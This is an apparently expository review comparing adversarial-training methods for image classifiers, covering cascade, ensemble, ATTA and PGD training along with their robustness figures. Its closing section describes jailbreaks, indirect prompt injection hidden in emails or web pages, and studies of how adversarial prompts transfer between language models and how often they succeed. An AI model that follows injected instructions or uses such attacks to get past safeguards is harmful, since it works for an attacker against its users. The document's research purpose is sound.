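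Adding feature squeezing, which here means rounding pixel values before classification, lowered the error on MNIST under the stronger PGD attack from 98.8% to 6.73%. This can't be real robustness, because the uniform grey image is still within the perturbation budget and the model can give it only one label. The attack must have failed to find adversarial examples within that budget.

The evaluation of the proxy version has a different weakness. The researchers trained one proxy to generate the training attacks and another to generate the test attacks, but both had the same architecture and training set. Attacks transfer especially well between similar networks, so the test attacks probably resembled the training attacks, and an attacker with a different kind of proxy might do better. Even under these favourable conditions, the error under transferred PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly,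 from 44.6% for the undefended network to 41.3% for the cascade. On SVHN it fell much further, from 71.4% to 44.5%.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into three families: penalising changes that would harm earlier tasks, replaying some of the old data, and giving each new task its own parameters. The 20% share of earlier attacks in Adversarial Model Cascades is a form of replay.

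Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting directly in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks for 100 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it for 10 passes on each of three further attacks: a spatial attack that slightly warps the image, an L-infinity attack, and an attack that shifts colours. The table shows robust accuracy when each stage used only the newest attack.

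| Latest training attack | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Spatial | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| L-infinity | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Training on the spatial attack lowered the network's L2 accuracy by 24 points, but training on the L-infinity attack restored it without any L2 examples. Spatial accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.9% over the next two stages. How much accuracy a network loses on earlier attacks therefore depends on how closely the new attack resembles them. By the end, the network classified only 2.5% of images correctly under all four attacks.

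Replay helped a great deal. When Dai and colleagues drew from all known attacks during fine-tuning, and more often from those that the network currently handled worst, the network classified 29.4% of images correctly under all four attacks. Adding a penalty on the distance between the network's logits for a clean image and for its attacked version raised the figure to 34.9%. This penalty closely resembles the embedding penalty of Na and colleagues.

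They justify it with a bound. Take two attacks, and let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the furthest that each can move the network's logits from their values on the clean image x, measured in L2 distance. The difference between the network's average losses under the two attacks then satisfies, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the network must do about equally well against both. It could still do badly against both, so experiments are needed to show that accuracy stays high. They show this to some extent, since with the penalty in both stages, training on the spatial attack alone reduced L2 accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.

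A sequence isn't clearly better than training on every attack from the start. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained from scratch correctly classified 37.4% of images under all four attacks, slightly more than the sequence with replay and the penalty, but it took 61 hours to train, compared with 27 for the sequence. The sequence had higher average accuracy across the attacks. Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch worked better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main advantage of a sequence is that a defender can respond to a newly published attack without retraining from scratch.

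*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) uses the third remedy, separate parameters. The method keeps a large pre-trained image model fixed and adds small trainable modules called experts. Each new attack gets its own router to combine the experts, and another network selects a router for each image. After a sequence of five attacks on ImageNet, the system classified 67% to 70% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46% to 58% for a transformer simply trained on one attack after another.

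Those accuracies are suspiciously high. AutoAttack normally reduces the accuracy of ImageNet defences severely, but here it lowered accuracy by less than two points from 70.3% on clean images, hardly more than FGSM did. The test may have used attack images prepared in advance instead of attacking the complete system, including its choice of router. If so, the result shows that the system can classify familiar attack images, which is a much weaker property than resisting an attacker who knows how it works.

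Wang and colleagues note that forgetting is worse when a sequence goes from difficult attacks to easy ones. This fits the finding that Adversarial Model Cascades work better when the weak attacks come first.

The same problem could arise in a longer version of Na and colleagues' cascade, which changes the source network at each stage rather than the attack method. Their 20-layer successor network, when trained without the penalty, had already lost some of its resistance to attacks from an undefended network. A third or fourth network might need to be trained on stored attacks from every earlier one.

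### Reusing attacks within one training run

A single training run can supply the sequence of models, because it produces a slightly different network after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats these versions as a sequence of defended networks. Its method, ATTA, starts each epoch's attack from the perturbations produced in the previous epoch.

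Attacks computed on a network one, two and three epochs before the end of training transferred well to the final version. Transfer was above 0.93 by two measures, one based on errors and one on loss, where 1 means that the attack does as much damage to the target as to the source. Transfer from separately trained copies was lower. A network changes little over one epoch, so a perturbation computed on an earlier version is still mostly effective.

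Ordinary PGD training discards each perturbation after use and starts the next attack from the clean image or a random point near it. ATTA stores the perturbation, adds as little as one gradient step on the current network, and clips the result to stay within ε of the original image, so the steps accumulate over time. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs produced as high a loss as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step attack.

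Training on CIFAR-10 shifts and flips the images at random, so a stored perturbation would no longer line up with its image. Na and colleagues avoided this by leaving out random cropping for their stored images. Zheng and colleagues instead reversed the shift or flip before storing the perturbation, which raised robust accuracy from 42.6% to 51.0%. They also discarded all perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, because the network changes quickly early in training and old perturbations become useless.

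The table compares one-step ATTA with standard PGD training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on MNIST (ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale) and a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031).

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one step | 15.8% | 226 s | 22.3% | 435 min |
| PGD, full (40 steps on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 96.2% | 3,933 s | 47.1% | 2,027 min |
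| ATTA, one step | 96.3% | 297 s | 51.0% | 134 min |

Zheng and colleagues describe this as 12.2 times faster on MNIST and 14.1 times on CIFAR-10, although dividing the training times gives 13.2 and 15.1. The MNIST saving comes from needing fewer attack steps, which explains only part of the saving on CIFAR-10. There, one-step PGD training and one-step ATTA compute the same number of gradients per image in each epoch, yet ATTA took less than a third of the time, probably because it ran for fewer epochs. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one accounts for a factor of about 4.7 in the speed-up, and the rest has little to do with transfer. But reuse clearly makes one-step training far more effective, since one-step PGD training reached only 22.3% robust accuracy.

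The evidence for ATTA's robustness comes from Zheng and colleagues' own tests, which predate AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step version of ATTA kept 52.6% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 46.8% for standard training. It kept 75.4% under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack but only 63.5% under FGSM, a single-step attack. An iterative attack should do more damage than a single-step one, so the 75.4% is weak evidence of robustness. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a two-step version reached 43.5% under 100-step PGD, about the same as Free, another fast training method.

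ATTA's perturbations change as the network trains, unlike the stored images in Na and colleagues' cascade. New weaknesses therefore start to influence the training attacks soon after they appear.

### Networks that train each other

In *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, Zukang Liao trains two networks, A and B, at the same time, each on clean images and attacks computed on the other. Neither trains on attacks against itself, which is meant to prevent gradient masking. If B were frozen and undefended, A's training would be ensemble adversarial training without the attacks computed on A.

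Liao used the randomised one-step attack at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The networks, a VGG-16 and a 50-layer ResNet, classified the faces in 26,580 photographs into eight age groups. Liao trained an extra classifier to distinguish each network's internal features for clean images from those for attacked images, and trained the network to make them indistinguishable.

Each network became much more resistant to attacks from the other. The VGG's accuracy under attacks from the ResNet rose from 35.4% to 52.4%, and the ResNet's accuracy under attacks from the VGG rose from 16.3% to 43.3%. Against attacks from two networks not used in training, accuracy was 1.5 to 5.1 percentage points higher than with ensemble adversarial training. This advantage almost disappeared on other data. The error rate was 26.4% instead of 27.0% on ImageNet, and slightly worse on MNIST, at 5.6% instead of 5.2%.

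The method gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access. Accuracy under the same one-step attack rose from 4.3% to 7.2% for the VGG and from 8.8% to 12.6% for the ResNet. Liao didn't test iterative attacks, which would probably have lowered accuracy further for both networks.

Training diverged when the two networks were identical ResNets with the same starting parameters. Liao suggests that each network was then effectively training on attacks against itself. Two ResNets with different starting parameters trained successfully. Na and colleagues recommend using the same starting parameters, but in their cascade the source network is already frozen when its successor trains, so the two can't change together.

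### Do repeated rounds converge?

In Liao's simultaneous training, accuracy on clean and attacked training images levelled off at about 90%, which Liao reports as convergence. That doesn't show that the networks had reached a state in which no new attack would do better. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeated rounds of attack and defence can go on forever without reaching such a state, even for a very simple classifier.

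They describe training as a game between an attacker and a defender. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and several features, and feature i has an average value of yμ_i. Given the label, the features are independent. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

while the attacker chooses a perturbation δ of at most ε per feature to maximise it. In each round, the attacker finds the best attack on the current classifier, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the attacked data.

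A feature is non-robust if ε is at least as large as |μ_i|, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. Suppose μ_i = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. On clean data, the feature averages +0.01 for the positive class, so the defender gives it a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.02, which moves the average to −0.01, and the defender switches to a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original feature, which moves the average to +0.03, and the defender switches back to a positive weight.

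Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough of these features, regularisation is strong enough and ε is more than twice each feature's average, the classifier keeps relying on them and the weights never converge.

The game has a stable solution, a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium classifier is unique and gives non-robust features zero weight. One attack that supports this equilibrium shifts each non-robust feature just enough to bring its average to zero, so the feature no longer gives the defender evidence for either class. In the example, this shift is smaller than the budget allows.

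In a simulation with one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features, alternating rounds of attack and training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. The worst attack on a linear classifier can be calculated from its weights, so the researchers could also minimise the worst-case loss directly. This gave 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

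This doesn't prove that a cascade of neural networks must cycle, because the theorem covers linear classifiers and assumes that both players find their exact best response and that the defender trains only on the latest attack. A finite sequence can also be useful without converging, since an engineer can stop at whichever model performs best. But in the example, the problem appears in the first round, when the second classifier resists the attack on the first one and is vulnerable to the opposite perturbation. Na and colleagues' unpenalised 20-layer successor showed a similar pattern.

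The example also suggests why it helps to keep older data. If the feature averages +0.01 on the clean half of the training inputs and −0.01 on the attacked half, its overall average is zero, much as in the equilibrium. The right proportion of clean to attacked inputs depends on ε.

Robustness also depends on how often the engineer updates the attack. On a task separating MNIST zeros from ones, Balcan and colleagues varied how many gradient steps the defender took before the attacker responded. With one step, alternating training was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss directly. With two, its robust accuracy fell by 10 points, and with three by almost 20. Standard PGD training recomputes the attack before every step, whereas Na and colleagues' second network takes tens of thousands of steps against the same stored images. It has only the clean images and fresh one-step attacks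 in each batch to stop it from overfitting to the stored ones.

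## Which source of training attacks gives the more robust network?

Training attacks can come from a defended predecessor (cascade training), from fixed undefended networks (ensemble training) or from the network being trained. Na and colleagues compared the first two. Cascade training did better against one white-box attack but not against a stronger one, and neither method was clearly better against transferred attacks. When the attacker has the network's parameters, both give much less protection than PGD training on the network's own attacks.

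### Cascade and ensemble training at 110 layers

Na and colleagues trained six 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 from the same starting parameters. Two trained only on their own one-step attacks. The two ensemble networks also trained on one-step attacks from two fixed, undefended ResNets, one with 20 layers and one with 110. The two cascade networks trained on their own one-step attacks and on stored iterative FGSM images from a defended 110-layer network trained earlier. One network in each pair also used the pivot form of the embedding penalty.

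The table shows the white-box results, with budgets on the 0–255 scale. The last two columns give the number of test images, out of 100, on which the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of more than 2 and more than 4 levels, respectively.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, over 2 | Carlini–Wagner, over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 25 | 4 |
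| Ensemble | 92.3% | 84.1% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 24 | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 20 | 5 |
| One-step, penalty | 92.3% | 81.6% | 91.6% | 20.9% | 32 | 7 |
| Ensemble, penalty | 91.3% | 77.6% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 38 | 16 |
| Cascade, penalty | 91.5% | 82.4% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 27 | 15 |

Without the penalty, the cascade network was 12.3 points more accurate than the ensemble network under iterative FGSM. With the penalty, the gap was 4.2 points. The penalty alone helped about as much as ensemble training alone.

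There is no such lead under the Carlini–Wagner attack. At 4 levels, the ensemble and cascade networks scored 6 and 5 without the penalty, and 16 and 15 with it. At 2 levels, the ensemble network did better both with and without the penalty, and the unpenalised cascade network did slightly worse than the network given plain one-step training. The sample of 100 images is too small to rank the two methods, since even the largest gap between them, 38 against 27, is less than two standard errors.

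Iterative FGSM takes five steps of one level each at ε = 4. Na and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 2,000 steps with each of 175 combinations of settings, or 350,000 steps per image. Iterative FGSM also produced the cascade's stored images, with the same step size and the same rule for the number of steps. The cascade's 12-point lead is therefore probably due largely to resistance to short attacks like those it trained on.

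Ensemble training, like cascade training, lowered accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16. This is partly a good sign. *Obfuscated Gradients* says one of the symptoms of misleading gradients is that a larger budget doesn't make an attack more successful. The two networks trained only on one-step attacks have this symptom, since their accuracy under FGSM rises when the budget grows from 2 to 16. The accuracy of all four ensemble and cascade networks falls over the same range. Accuracy under large one-step attacks is a poor measure of robustness here, because the three networks that did best on FGSM at ε = 16 did worst on iterative FGSM.

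Combining the penalty with attacks from another network lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Na and colleagues suggest that the more varied attacks put more images close to a decision boundary. When the penalty pulls those images back towards their clean versions, it may also pull clean images of other classes towards the boundary.

### Transferred attacks in both directions

For the transfer test, Na and colleagues trained a second set of seven networks from different starting parameters, one for each of the six methods and one undefended. They computed iterative FGSM images at ε = 16 on each of these networks and applied them to the first set, then repeated the test with the two sets swapped. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy in each direction and the source network whose images caused it.

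| Target's training | First direction | Sets swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 27.9% (ensemble) | 41.0% (ensemble, penalty) |
| Ensemble | 54.7% (ensemble, penalty) | 39.5% (ensemble) |
| Cascade | 56.4% (undefended) | 39.0% (ensemble, penalty) |
| One-step, penalty | 39.6% (ensemble) | 44.3% (ensemble, penalty) |
| Ensemble, penalty | 67.7% (ensemble) | 45.5% (ensemble, penalty) |
| Cascade, penalty | 63.9% (ensemble) | 40.9% (ensemble, penalty) |

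In the first direction, both methods roughly doubled the worst-case accuracy of one-step training. In the swapped test, however, the unpenalised ensemble and cascade networks both did slightly worse than the network trained only on its own one-step attacks.

With the penalty, ensemble training outperformed the cascade in both directions, by 3.8 and 4.6 points. After the swap, the cascade version with the penalty had a worst-case accuracy of 40.9%, below the 44.3% for the penalty alone, although Na and colleagues write that combining the penalty with either method gave better worst-case accuracy. Their claim does hold for the ensemble version.

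Swapping the sets changed the worst-case accuracy of a single method by up to 23 points. The gaps between ensemble and cascade training are all below 5 points, which is too small to rank the two methods from this experiment.

In every comparison, attacks from an undefended network did more damage to the cascade networks than to the ensemble ones. Without the penalty, cascade accuracy under these attacks was 56.4% and 62.1% in the two directions, and ensemble accuracy was 77.9% and 82.7%. With the penalty, the figures were 71.9% and 72.2% for the cascade networks, and 78.2% and 81.5% for the ensemble networks. The difference is probably because only the ensemble networks train on attacks from undefended networks.

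The cascade network did, however, resist attacks from an unpenalised ensemble-trained source better than the ensemble network did in three of the four comparisons, by 5 to 22 points. This fits the earlier finding that networks are most vulnerable to attacks from networks trained in the same way.

In the first direction, attacks from the undefended source did the most damage to the unpenalised cascade network, which is why Na and colleagues claimed to have broken the "chicken and egg problem". But after the swap, attacks from the penalised ensemble network and a second cascade network did the most damage, and both of those networks were defended.

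### Separating the source from the attack

Even a clear win for the cascade wouldn't have shown that defended sources are better, because the two methods differ in several other ways.

| | Ensemble training | Cascade training |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Two undefended networks, 20 and 110 layers | One defended network, 110 layers, trained with the penalty |
| Attack | One-step | Iterative |
| Source's starting parameters | Different from the new network's | Same as the new network's |
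| Attacked images | Computed during training on random crops | Stored in advance from the central crop |

Any of these could produce a difference, but the type of attack matters most, because iterative attacks usually come closer to the worst case whichever network they come from. The cascade's lead under iterative FGSM may therefore be unrelated to its defended source.

A controlled experiment would train networks in four ways, crossing the two kinds of source with the two kinds of attack:

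- one-step attacks from an undefended source
- iterative attacks from an undefended source
- one-step attacks from a defended source
- iterative attacks from a defended source

Na and colleagues trained only the first and last of these, roughly, as their ensemble and cascade networks. All four networks would have one source each, with the same source depth, number of stored images, budgets and share of attacks computed on the network being trained. The engineer would run the whole experiment twice, once with shared starting parameters and once with separate ones, and repeat every training run several times to measure chance variation. The tests would include a strong white-box attack and transferred attacks from new sources of every kind.

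The predecessor's defence would add nothing if iterative attacks from an undefended source were just as useful in training. This is quite possible at 110 layers, where a defended source with separate starting parameters had little or no advantage over an undefended one in attacking a network trained on one-step attacks.

PubDef comes closer to a fair test because all of its training attacks used PGD. Removing the undefended source did the least harm. But PubDef measured only resistance to transferred attacks, and its defended sources were trained in different ways.

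### Training on the network's own iterative attacks

A result from optimisation theory, Danskin's theorem, explains why it is worth recomputing the attack before every update, as PGD training does. For one image, write the worst-case loss as

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

If the loss is smooth and has a single worst perturbation δ*, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

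If an engineer finds the worst perturbation for the network being trained and holds it fixed, a small enough training step on it will lower the worst-case loss. A step on a perturbation transferred from another network is not guaranteed to do so. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image raises the loss to 2.0, while one computed on a predecessor raises it to 0.5. Training on the predecessor's perturbation might lower the 0.5 to 0.4 and leave the worst-case loss at 2.0.

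The theorem's conditions don't fully hold for real networks, because common components make the loss non-smooth at some points and PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues argue that the gradient is still good enough in practice, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during their training.

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at ε = 8, kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack with the same budget, and the ordinary-width version kept 43.7%. Networks of both widths trained on FGSM images kept 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues also say that training on attacks from similar networks, as Tramèr and colleagues do, is not an effective white-box defence, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for the resulting networks.

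*Obfuscated Gradients* compares cascade and PGD training at a smaller budget of 0.015 on the 0–1 scale, or 3.8 levels. It reports the cascade's accuracy as 16% in the text and 15% in its summary of results, compared with over 70% for PGD training. The cascade figures seem to come from Na and colleagues' own Carlini–Wagner results at 4 levels, where the penalised cascade scored 15 out of 100 and the penalised ensemble network scored 16. The 16% in the text may therefore come from the wrong row.

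The networks have different architectures and faced different attacks, and the cascade's figure comes from only 100 images. None of this is likely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The sampling error on 15 out of 100 is about 7 points either way, and Mądry and colleagues' network of ordinary width kept 43.7% accuracy at twice the budget.

The same paper treats the cascade as a weak but honestly evaluated defence. It examined nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018, found that seven relied on misleading gradients, and broke six of those completely. The other two, cascade and PGD training, didn't rely on misleading gradients. The researchers couldn't reduce the accuracy that Na and colleagues had claimed for the cascade, and they credit that team with running a strong attack itself.

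On MNIST, the gap is much smaller. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, and Na and colleagues' penalised network, trained without iterative attacks, kept 88.9% under iterative FGSM. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding MNIST pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. MNIST results are therefore weak evidence about which source of attacks is better.

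PGD training needs a large network. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify clean images. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that training against L-infinity attacks also gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

### The most robust networks today

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its CIFAR-10 table as of April 2026, with a budget of 8 levels, Mądry and colleagues' defence ranks 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy. The leader, a very large wide ResNet from 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first in June 2026. The CIFAR-100 leader has 42.66% robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the CIFAR-10 table holds 98 robust models published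 between 2018 and 2024, so it may miss recent progress. The table includes neither cascade nor ensemble adversarial training.

Both leaders use adversarial training with synthetic images, 300 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training in detail. It reports 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, both slightly above the leaders, but its network isn't in the table.

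They train a vision transformer with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and KL measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in these probabilities under attack, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attack takes ten steps on the network being trained. TRADES resembles Na and colleagues' embedding penalty, which also compares the network's responses to a clean image and its attacked copy, but Na and colleagues used weaker attacks.

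Much of the rise from 44% to about 74% came from data and scale. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training the same. Their smaller transformer had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on real images, and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. The leaderboard therefore shows that training on a network's own attacks can make it quite robust, given enough images. Nobody seems to have entered a cascade, so the leaderboard doesn't show how one would do with the same images.

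*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a preprint, reports a higher figure of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Its network behaves randomly, so the evaluation uses a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs. That attack suits such a defence, but the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Randomised defences also have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced one to 0% at a similar budget by averaging over just ten runs. The new defence needs testing with independent attacks before it can count as better.

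### What each method costs

The main practical argument for transferred attacks has been that they save computation. The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for Na and colleagues' schedule of 94,000 batches, each with 64 clean and 64 attacked images. One unit is a forward and backward pass of one image through a 110-layer network. The cascade row assumes that half of the attacked images come from storage.

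| Training | Sources already available | Sources trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks on itself | 18 million | 18 million |
| Ensemble, two undefended sources | 18 million | 32 million |
| Cascade, one defended source | 24 million | 42 million |
| Seven-step PGD on itself | 54 million | 54 million |

Training on 128 images in each batch accounts for 12 million units in every row. The cascade adds 3 million for fresh one-step attacks and 8.5 million for the stored images, and training the predecessor takes another 18 million. An engineer who starts from nothing therefore saves only about a quarter compared with PGD training. The saving grows if several successors use the same stored images, since each extra successor needs about 15 million. It would also be larger compared with Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD training, which attacks every image in the batch and would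 need about 96 million.

Methods that train a network on its own attacks with less computation have weakened this argument. These "fast" methods use one-step attacks or reuse gradient computations, and are designed to avoid the gradient masking that spoiled early one-step training. Three of them score between 41.47% and 43.93% on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of full PGD training, and two of them use a much smaller network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares methods on a single architecture. On CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single gradient step, kept 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 23.8% for ten-step PGD training.

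One-step training can still fail at larger budgets. With a budget of 32 levels, N-FGSM fell to 0.0%, while PGD training kept 4.1%. A penalty designed to prevent this collapse raised the one-step method to 3.5%. But at ordinary budgets, an engineer who wants white-box robustness with little compute now has better options than storing a predecessor's attacks.

The most robust networks take a lot of computation to train. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their best transformer for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At the speed they report, and assuming 50,000 images per epoch, this would take about 43 hours. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% and would need under three hours for 2,000 epochs.

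### When the attacker can't see the network

Transferred attacks may be the better source if the attacker never obtains the parameters. A network that only has to resist transferred attacks can keep weaknesses that those attacks don't exploit, and so lose less accuracy on clean images. Ensemble training reduced clean accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, and PubDef gave higher accuracy than white-box adversarial training both on clean images and under transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a study by Xiao and colleagues, in which attacks came from a network trained to generate them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ensemble-trained networks often resisted these attacks better than networks trained on iterative attacks.

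No such result exists for the cascade. Na and colleagues tested transferred attacks with perturbations of 16 pixel levels and Mądry and colleagues used 8, so the penalised cascade's worst-case accuracies of 63.9% and 40.9% can't be compared with the 64.2% that the PGD-trained network kept under attacks from its own copy. The evidence for transfer-based defence supports a varied pool of sources much more strongly than a single defended predecessor.

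*Obfuscated Gradients* advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training method and can query the network. Such an attacker can train a copy in the same way. If the network returns confidence scores, the attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one in both directions takes 6,144 queries, though more efficient methods need far fewer. Tramèr and colleagues note that this attack fails if the network returns only a label, but an attacker can still use labels to train a substitute.

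Transfer-based training therefore suits a service that runs the network on its own servers, limits queries, and would be harmed more by lower accuracy on ordinary inputs than by an occasional successful attack. It is a poor choice for a network inside a phone app, where an attacker can extract the parameters and use them to run PGD directly on the network.

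## Does the approach carry over to language models?

The approach carries over in part. Adversarial prompts sometimes transfer between language models, especially between models that represent text in similar ways, and developers now train new models on attacks that worked against older ones. In the best-documented case, the new model resisted the old attacks well but was much more vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Na and colleagues' cascade had the same weakness on images.

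A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two kinds of attack matter here. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user.

### What changes when the input is text

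An attacker can brighten a pixel by one level but can't change a word by a tiny amount. A small step along the gradient, as in FGSM, would usually land at a point that corresponds to no text. Attackers with access to a model's parameters can still use the gradient to find candidate replacement tokens, but they then have to run the model to see which ones help. Other attacks use a second language model to write and revise the prompts.

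Text also has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on pixel changes. That limit keeps an image's correct label the same, but a harmful request doesn't need one because it stays harmful however much text surrounds it. For attacks that add a trigger, a string of often meaningless tokens, the trigger's length is a rough substitute for ε. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger cut a small model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%.

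The number of attempts is another possible budget, and a success rate is hard to interpret without it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a model that Anthropic released in late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed over 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

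Success is also harder to define. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes judgment, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collect ten replies to each prompt and have a judge model score each from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. They find that weaker judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, which makes transfer look more common than it is. Prompt injection is easier to score, because the model either takes the action the attacker wanted or doesn't.

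### Do adversarial prompts transfer?

The idea that adversarial triggers transfer widely between language models comes mostly from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used gradients to find triggers on small open models and reported that these also worked on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this claim on 13 open models. They made three triggers on each of three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each trigger increased the share of harmful replies. Some triggers transferred to models with little safety training. But the average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, which were all trained with preference optimisation,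 which rewards the answers people or other models prefer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The models' vulnerability to triggers depended heavily on the type of safety training. Triggers were faster to find on models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers than on preference-trained models, and they also transferred more easily to the imitation-trained models. Several of these models looked safe without a trigger, as the group's rates of harmful replies to unsafe requests ranged from 0.2% to 20%, averaged over five benchmarks.

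Meade and colleagues found that adversarial triggers made on one preference-trained language model did not consistently transfer to others, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2-Chat. Similarly trained image classifiers, in comparison, tend to share weaknesses. But the attack often failed even on the model used to make the triggers. Triggers made on the 13B version raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models share weaknesses, and a stronger attack might have transferred better.

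### Similar representations

Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran all 10,329 resulting prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

To compare two models, they recorded each model's internal representation of 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. If G_A and G_B are the sets of neighbour links in models A and B, their similarity is

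$$m=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}.$$

The measure is 1 if every prompt has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if none do. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse harmful requests.

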